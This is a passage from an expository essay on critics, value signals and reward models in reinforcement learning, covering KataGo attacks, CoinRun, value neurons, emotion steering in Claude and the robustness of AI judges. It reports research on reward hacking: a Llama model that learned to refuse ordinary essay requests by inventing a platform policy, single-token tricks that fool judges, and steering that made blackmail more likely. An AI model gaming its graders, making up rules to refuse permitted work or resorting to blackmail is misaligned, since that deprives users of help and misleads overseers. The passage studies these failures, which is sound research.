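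The defenses did make attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round system won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks also took little computing compared with finding new ones, which took 18 times as much in the nine-round defense. Reward does correct a value head's mistakes, but what KataGo learned from one ring carried over poorly to others.

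### A critic that learned the wrong cue

A much simpler change than the attack on KataGo can mislead a critic if two things always occurred together in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

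The reward was correct throughout, since agents earned it only by reaching the coin. But the coin was always beside the final wall, so a critic that valued the wall would have made the same predictions, and the same prediction errors, as one that valued the coin. More training on the same levels couldn't have separated them. When the researchers compared the critic's output on images with and without a coin, they found that it gave high values to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

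The agent's actions also didn't match the critic's values. The critic gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, but the agent ran past the wall if it could. We therefore can't infer an agent's goal from its critic. After training, an agent like this acts without using the critic, so the critic's errors do harm mainly through how they shaped the agent during training. In KataGo, by contrast, the value head still influences every move.

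More varied training solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed at random in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew they needed to separate the coin from the end of the level. KataGo's developer also knew about the rings and added examples of them to its training, with much less success.

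### Value heads on unfinished solutions

A language model's critic has to estimate the value of unfinished answers, many of them unlike those it was trained on. *VinePPO* (2024) measured the accuracy of these estimates on partial solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers had the model complete each partial solution 256 times and treated the share of correct completions as the true value. If the true chance of a correct completion is 50%, this share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to check the critic against.

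The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to only about 65%. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and for most of training it was little better than chance at picking the best next step. Its estimates also became less accurate as solutions progressed. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps vary more. VinePPO drops the critic and estimates each step's value by completing the solution several times. Its estimates were 70–90% accurate and improved toward the end of a solution, but each one requires the model to generate more text.

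*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes an error called value flattening, in which the critic's forecast barely moves even when the true chance of success jumps or drops sharply from one step to the next. In the earlier example of a failed three-step solution, forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 put most of the blame on the bad second step. A flattened critic might forecast 0.5 each time. The errors would then be 0, 0 and −0.5, and under PPO's one-step rule, only the last step would be blamed. In a simple maze game, the flattening got worse as the maze grew, so it may also get worse as agents take on longer tasks.

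*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from an attempt to locate mistakes with a critic. The critic's forecast didn't fall when the model made an error that later led to a contradiction. The researchers explain that the critic predicts whether the final answer will be correct, not whether the current step is. This can't be the whole explanation, because an accurate forecast of the final answer should also fall at a serious error, unless the model usually corrects such errors. The evidence is preliminary, but it fits the idea that critics respond more to the visible signs of an error than to the error itself.

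The correct forecast also changes during training. *TPPO* (2026) points out that a critic estimates how often the current model would succeed from a given point. As the model improves, the correct estimate for the same partial solution may rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The critic's old forecasts are then outdated even for texts familiar from training, much as an animal's cached values become outdated when its needs change.

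Newer methods have reduced the compute that critics need and made them more useful. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces one large critic with several small ones. A single small critic did worse than ordinary PPO, but a group of them did better with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Developers can also use disagreement among the critics as a sign of uncertainty, which a single forecast of 0.5 does not provide. But disagreement won't reveal a mistake that all the critics share. For example, several critics trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels might all value the wall.

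The frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic* worked surprisingly well as a reward. Training on its continuous forecasts produced higher accuracy than ordinary PPO, which had correct answers to check against. Rounding the forecasts to pass or fail reduced accuracy to the level of ordinary PPO but made training more stable. The critic could also judge cut-off attempts almost as accurately as complete ones. Telling a promising attempt from a hopeless one is easier than finding the step where an attempt went wrong, so these results don't conflict with the poor ones above. The experiments used one family of 4-billion-parameter models and only mathematical reasoning, so they don't show how such a critic would handle a new kind of task.

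### Value signals without a value head

Many developers train language models without a critic, but the models may still form something like one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found temporal difference signals inside Llama 3 70B while it solved reinforcement learning problems presented in its prompt. The model's parameters didn't change during these problems, so it was learning from the rewards in the prompt.

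To find value neurons in ordinary reasoning, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, on a language model's internal state. They then removed the inputs the probe relied on least, and its predictions hardly got worse even when very few inputs remained. These remaining inputs are the value neurons, each a single number in the model's internal state at a given layer.

To find "dopamine neurons," the researchers divided answers into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the change in its success rate from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error. They then trained a second probe to predict the larger changes and again kept the few neurons it relied on most. Activity in one of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

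The signals are useful but weak. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons could tell a problem it would solve from one it would fail with about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' ratings of their own confidence reached 52%. Question length alone reached 62%, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both tests, so some of the signal may reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

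Value neurons also appear in much the same places before and after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two models that other developers had trained from it in different ways. Each shared roughly 45% of its top 1% of value neurons with the base model, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about 1%. Reinforcement learning apparently didn't create most of this signal.

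A dopamine probe trained on harder mathematics problems also helped a model solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The model's accuracy was 94.4% when it used the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs, compared with 90.7% when it chose at random. GSM8K differs only slightly from the training data, since both sets contain mathematics problems with definite answers. Choosing among four paragraphs also puts little optimization pressure on the signal.

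In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reaching one emoji in a text-based maze and punished it for reaching another. Neither emoji had good or bad associations beforehand. They compared the model's internal states after rewarded and punished moves to find a direction that separated the two, then "steered" the model by adding that direction to its internal state as it wrote. Steering toward punishment made the model express doubt about its answers, refuse more requests and repeatedly interrupt its own reasoning, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. It had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the direction must have existed before that training.

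Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that Han and colleagues measured the direction on the mathematics problems just after telling the model whether its answer was right. Those measurements show that the direction responds to feedback in a new setting, but not that it predicts success there.

### Silencing the value neurons

If models rely on these signals to reason, removing them should make reasoning worse. As described earlier, silencing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut mathematics accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, with results ranging from 37.0% to 1.2% depending on the layer. Silencing neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next word did not reduce accuracy, and silencing those chosen by a standard method for finding important neurons reduced it only to 65.8%.

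Factual recall changed little, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Reasoning got worse on all three tests, including GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically connected to reward.

There are good reasons for doubt. Xu and colleagues tested factual recall in only one layer, the one where silencing did the least damage to mathematics, so we don't know whether the model could still recall facts when its mathematics accuracy was 1.2%. Accuracy that low suggests a general breakdown, since a model that had lost only its sense of progress could presumably still solve some easy problems.

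Factual answers are also much shorter. Suppose silencing these neurons ruins one word in 200, and a single ruined word spoils the answer. Then 95% of ten-word answers would be unaffected, but only 22% of 300-word solutions. We would see the same pattern of results even if the neurons had nothing to do with value.

Xu and colleagues add that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. They also worry that some value neurons are just unusually active, but silencing several known kinds of unusually active or influential units in the mildest layer did much less damage. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

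Steering a signal can also change decisions even when silencing it has little effect, which means that a signal can influence decisions without being necessary for them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction inside Google's Gemma 3 27B that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Steering along it changed the model's choices, but Williams notes that removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger model.

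### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sutskever wondered whether a model could acquire what the brain-damaged man had lost by training on enough text. Research at Anthropic suggests that models learn something about emotions this way, and that what they learn affects their behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm."

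These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy. Much of the variation among the emotions lay along a single line from bad to good, and positions on that line had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings.

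Steering with these directions changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another 50% of the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added, or about 15% with "hostile" added.

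Steering also changed more serious behavior. In one test, the model could use incriminating information to blackmail someone who blocked its goals. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more likely and increased reward hacking. Adding "loving" increased flattery. CMOtech, a trade publication, reports that adding "calm" reduced cheating.

A single scale from bad to good can't explain these results. Williams notes that adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, though the two are at opposite ends of that scale. Desperation must contribute something that sadness doesn't, perhaps a sense that the usual options have run out. This supports commentators' objection that emotions carry more information than one number.

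The results don't show that Claude has a value function made of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The same directions represent the emotions of a user or a story character, depending on who is speaking. Williams argues that this makes them look more like knowledge about emotions than emotional states. Williams adds that tracking success differs from feeling good, since a chess player can know they are losing without being upset.

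Sutskever's argument depends more on whether these representations guide the model well than on whether the model feels anything. The model formed them while learning to predict human text, in which desperate people sometimes cheat. If an unfamiliar task activates the model's "desperate" direction more strongly, the model may act as a desperate character would, whether or not that helps with the task.

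### How far the comparison with brain damage goes

The model with silenced value neurons resembles EVR in that damage to a small part of each seemed to spare knowledge but impair the ability to use it.

But EVR still did well on intelligence tests, so he might have passed a mathematics test that the silenced model failed. He struggled with everyday decisions, where there's no answer to calculate. Xu and colleagues didn't test the model on such decisions.

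The two kinds of damage also differ physically. Surgery damaged a region of EVR's brain containing neurons with many functions, and he lived with the damage for years. Xu and colleagues selected individual numbers because a probe could use them to predict success, and set them to zero without letting the model adapt. Every later layer builds on the early ones, so the damage could spread through the whole network. Xu and colleagues say that "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" are analogies for a role in computation and don't establish a biological match.

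A brain can also lose one area that carries value signals and keep others. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from two areas of the prefrontal cortex and two of the striatum in a pair of macaques. All four areas tracked rewards, and neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate, a part of the striatum, also carried estimates of how good each choice was. EVR's surgery damaged a different area, so he may have kept many of his value signals.

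A fairer comparison would test whether a model can give up a choice that used to be rewarded, which is what patients with ventromedial damage find hardest. Researchers could reward a model in its prompt for making one choice, then reverse the rule. If silencing value neurons affects a model as this damage affects people, the model should be able to state the new rule but keep making the old choice.

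## Do judges that reason or give several scores hold up better?

People can work out what would follow from an option instead of acting on their first feeling about it, and they often have several conflicting reactions. An ordinary reward model reads an answer once and outputs one number. Some developers now have the model write out its reasoning before it scores an answer, and others replace the single score with several.

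### From written reasons to a score

*RRC* (2026) describes the generative reward model, which keeps a language model's ability to write instead of only outputting a score. Given instructions, a question and one or more answers, it can write an assessment before giving its verdict. A rubric-based judge also receives a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer includes advice on when to call an ambulance.

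Training still requires a number, so the developer converts the verdict back into one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common method for judges that compare two answers, A and B. The score for A is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "A" as its verdict, which is −0.22 if that probability is 80% and −3.0 if it is 5%. For a judge that grades from 0 to 9, the developer can use the average grade, weighted by probability. A 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 give a score of 7.4. The model in training learns only from that number, whatever the judge wrote beforehand.

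Writing out its reasoning can help a judge because it can solve the problem itself, or check each step, before giving a verdict. But the verdict is still a learned response to what the judge has written, just as KataGo's search still relied on its value head.

### Questions unlike those in training

*GRAM* (2025) compared both designs on 1,000 examples similar to their training data and 3,000 from RewardBench, and found that the generative models generalized better. The clearest evidence that reasoning helps with unfamiliar questions comes from a critic rather than a reward model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a critic that reasons before it forecasts success, and compared it with an ordinary value head. The reasoning critic's squared error was modestly lower on problems like those in training. Its advantage grew on less familiar questions, and on AIME24, a set of hard competition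 problems, its error was less than half the value head's. The value head also got worse as the language model changed during training, while the reasoning critic stayed reliable.

Other gains are small. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative reward models in three specialist areas and then tested them on ordinary chat. The usual method, which mixes the three areas in one training run, lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 58.1%, while the paper's own method raised it to 61.0%. On comparing pairs of creative writing, however, the paper's method scored 65.0% and the usual method 67.7%. A judge that can write its reasons therefore still depends on how it was trained.

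Writing out reasoning may add very little on a familiar task. *SHE* (2025) used reward models to train a system that judges how relevant products are to a shopper's search. The system scored 77.3 out of 100 with a single-score reward model and 77.7 with a generative one. *SHE* also criticizes the single-score model because its scores couldn't be explained.

### Training a model against a reasoning judge

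Nothing in these tests searched for the reward models' mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added such a search in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Following Gao's method, they used a large model in place of human raters. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it grades, and used about 164,000 of its grades to train smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained other language models against each small judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

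The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand and what happened when models trained against them. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's grades for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
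| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers barely predicted whether models would learn to exploit a judge. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and models still learned to exploit it. Larger score-only judges took longer to fail and produced better models at the peak, but all of them eventually failed, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it. The small reasoning judges seemed to avoid this problem.

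Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and said that platform policy forbade such essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy banning exactly this request. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy, and gpt-oss-120b gave it high grades. The strategy still worked after the grading instructions were rewritten to target it.

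The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, did even better. In its answers, it made up extra requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

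Slower judgment therefore changed how the training failed. Models trained with a score-only judge could earn high scores from it with answers that gpt-oss-120b, the stand-in for true quality, rated poorly. Models trained with a reasoning judge had to find more persuasive answers, which took many of them 700 to 1,000 training steps, and those answers also earned undeserved high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had looked only at the grades.

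### What the extra reasoning costs

The reasoning judges wrote an average of 982 tokens about each answer, while an ordinary reward model writes nothing. They ran for about 120 hours on as many machines as were used to train the language model. Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute, because eight answers make 28 pairs, and training this way took roughly six times as long.

Shorter reasoning uses less computing but weakens the judge. When an 8B judge's reasoning was cut to about 200 tokens, its agreement with gpt-oss-120b fell from 89.3 to 86.0, and at 43 tokens it fell to 79.9. The models trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning also showed the worst reward hacking of the three. *RRC*, which ranks new answers against a set of reference answers, produced better training results when it used more computing on each judgment. Neither result shows how much reasoning would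 be enough, and the Llama model's tricks worked against the judges that reasoned longest.

### Judges fooled by very little

Much simpler tricks can fool some AI judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges responses that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Many judges often marked these as correct, even though they were given the right answer for comparison. The researchers then trained a judge, Master-RM, on examples of empty openings marked as wrong. It resisted these tricks and was 95% and 87% accurate on two benchmarks of ordinary answers, better than GPT-4o. Like KataGo's extra training against the original ring attack, this fixes a known trick but doesn't show that a new search would fail to find others.

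A judge without access to the right answer has to rely on how plausible a solution looks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on grade-school mathematics problems against such judges, which answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The table gives results on problems not used in training, for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps.

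| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges within a family held up better, but the two 7B judges differed a great deal, so size doesn't predict this well across families. The small model's accuracy did not improve even with the best judge. The judge may not be the reason, because rewarding the model for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers, but no more than 4 points at any stage with any of the judges.

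The wrong answers were often fluent. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the solution. A judge that did the addition itself would have caught this, so reasoning should help here. The judge would still miss mistakes that it also makes in its own reasoning.

Wang's results suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model it grades. The 3B judge had about six times as many parameters as the smaller language model, and the 7B judge had about five times as many as the larger one, yet the 3B judge reached the same degree of failure 3.5 times sooner. This doesn't fit some researchers' expectation that a judge fails mainly when it is weak relative to the model it grades, but twelve pairings of model and judge are too few to separate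 the effects of ability and lead.

### Judging research proposals

A careful judge can find the right answer to an addition problem, but whether a research proposal is worth pursuing may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models, given two AI safety proposals, could choose the one that experienced researchers would.

Ten researchers graded 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had graded one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs that remained, other researchers' grades matched the chosen labels about 77% of the time.

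The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time when it reasoned as long as it could and 48% when it reasoned briefly. It was the only model that consistently improved with more reasoning. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment on this test. However, with 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

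Even with longer reasoning, the judge models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

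A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before their discussions. The labels may therefore reflect quick impressions too, and a model could disagree with them and be right. Nobody can tell from this test, because it doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals led to better research.

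Models judge better when they can gather evidence, because reasoning alone draws only on what they already believe, and evidence can show that a belief is wrong. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used models to help a research agent choose which machine learning experiments to run in full, since each can take days of computing. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when a model reasoned about the candidates first, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

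### What an ensemble can catch

The other remedy is to use several scores. A developer can train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random settings. Their scores tend to be similar for answers like those in the training data, so a wide spread suggests that an answer is unlike them. A cautious developer can use the lowest score each answer receives. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer first has to put the models' scores on a common scale.

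Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Strange and useless | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Neat list with a serious mistake | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Using Model 1 alone or averaging the three scores would select the useless answer. Taking the lowest score rules that answer out, because the other two models give it low scores, but it then selects the list with the mistake, which all three models score too high.

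Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this on a version of Gao's experiment. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among real raters. When they used an ensemble to pick the best of many sampled answers, taking the lowest score any model gave nearly eliminated overoptimization. Averaging the scores and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models worked about as well. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

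*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Reward models that do equally well on familiar answers can score a trained model's answers very differently, and ensembles rely on this disagreement. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in their later training, but neither type eliminated reward hacking. For example, models trained to be helpful learned to write their answers as lists, which every member of the ensemble scored higher.

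We would expect this if members inherit some of their biases from the same base model and the rest from the same raters. Using different companies' models should help, since the two 7B judges in Wang's experiment had such different weaknesses. But different companies' models can also share weaknesses. The Llama model learned its false refusals from a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen, and those refusals also worked on GPT-4.1.

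An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computing as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *WARM* by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network. In a summarization task, a model trained against that network won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model. But the merged network outputs only one score, so we can't tell from it whether the original models disagreed.

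### Separate scores for separate qualities

A multi-attribute reward model scores separate qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and combines them with weights, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing. The separate scores are similar to the reward bases that could explain how rats short of salt changed their behavior so quickly. Suppose answer X scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, while answer Y scores 2 and 4. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.2, X wins by 3.2 to 2.8. If the developer raises the weight of brevity to 0.5 for a user in a hurry, Y wins by 4.0 to 3.5 without any retraining.

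One such model, ArmoRM, scores 19 qualities and uses a small network to choose the weights for each request. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report that many of the scores rose with an answer's length, which they had to correct for. Scores for different qualities can therefore share errors, just as members of an ensemble can. The weights also can't help with a quality that nobody thought to score.

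Separate scores can still be overoptimized. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) found that each score in a combination is useful only up to a point, which depends on how closely that score is related to the others. The paper's method stops encouraging a quality once its score reaches that point. This works somewhat like fullness, which reduces the value of more food without affecting the value of water. However, the developer needs some measure of true quality to find each point.

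A reward model can also predict a range of scores, as some dopamine neurons seem to do for rewards. The range can show that half of raters would love an answer and half would hate it, which an average hides. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on a mix of judgments, some favoring helpful answers and others harmless ones. The predicted ranges showed where these aims conflicted. Choosing answers by the low end of the range made a chatbot less likely to comply with harmful requests.

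A wide range is a useful warning, but a reward model can also be wrong when its range is narrow. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained produced a probability for every grade from 0 to 9, and training used the average. By the end, most models were getting averages close to 9, which is possible only if nearly all the probability is on the top grade. The range had therefore become very narrow just when the judges were most mistaken.

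### Can a slow judge train a fast one?

If a reasoning judge takes too much compute to grade every answer, a developer can have it grade many examples once and train a fast reward model to reproduce the results. *Z-Reward* (2026) does this for image generators, training a reward model to output the results of reasoning as a range of scores. In the brain, inferred values may train cached ones in a similar way.

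The score-only judges in Liu's experiment had already learned this way, since all their training grades came from a model that reasoned at length. They learned to match those grades well, but not to grade new types of answers. On ordinary answers, a fast judge can reach the right grade from signs such as a confident tone or good formatting. If those signs didn't match an answer's quality, the slower judge would detect the mismatch, but a fast judge trained on its grades would not.

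Developers can at least detect these errors. As the models in training learned to exploit the fast judges, gpt-oss-120b gave them lower grades, so a developer who occasionally checked its grades would have known to stop training. Retraining the fast judge on new grades for the latest answers would probably help too, for the same reason that fresh human judgments do.

Small judges learned better when they copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its grades, but this also created a more serious problem. A 4B judge that learned to reason without gpt-oss-120b's examples agreed with it almost as often as a 4B judge trained on them, yet only the tricks learned against the judge trained on the examples also worked on gpt-oss-120b. One explanation is that this judge had copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its methods. The same tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which suggests that some of these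 weaknesses are common among AI judges, although OpenAI made both of the larger models.

More grades from gpt-oss-120b would not correct these errors, because it makes them too. A developer who used it both to train the fast judge and to check the results would have seen both sets of grades rise. People found the false refusals only by reading the answers.
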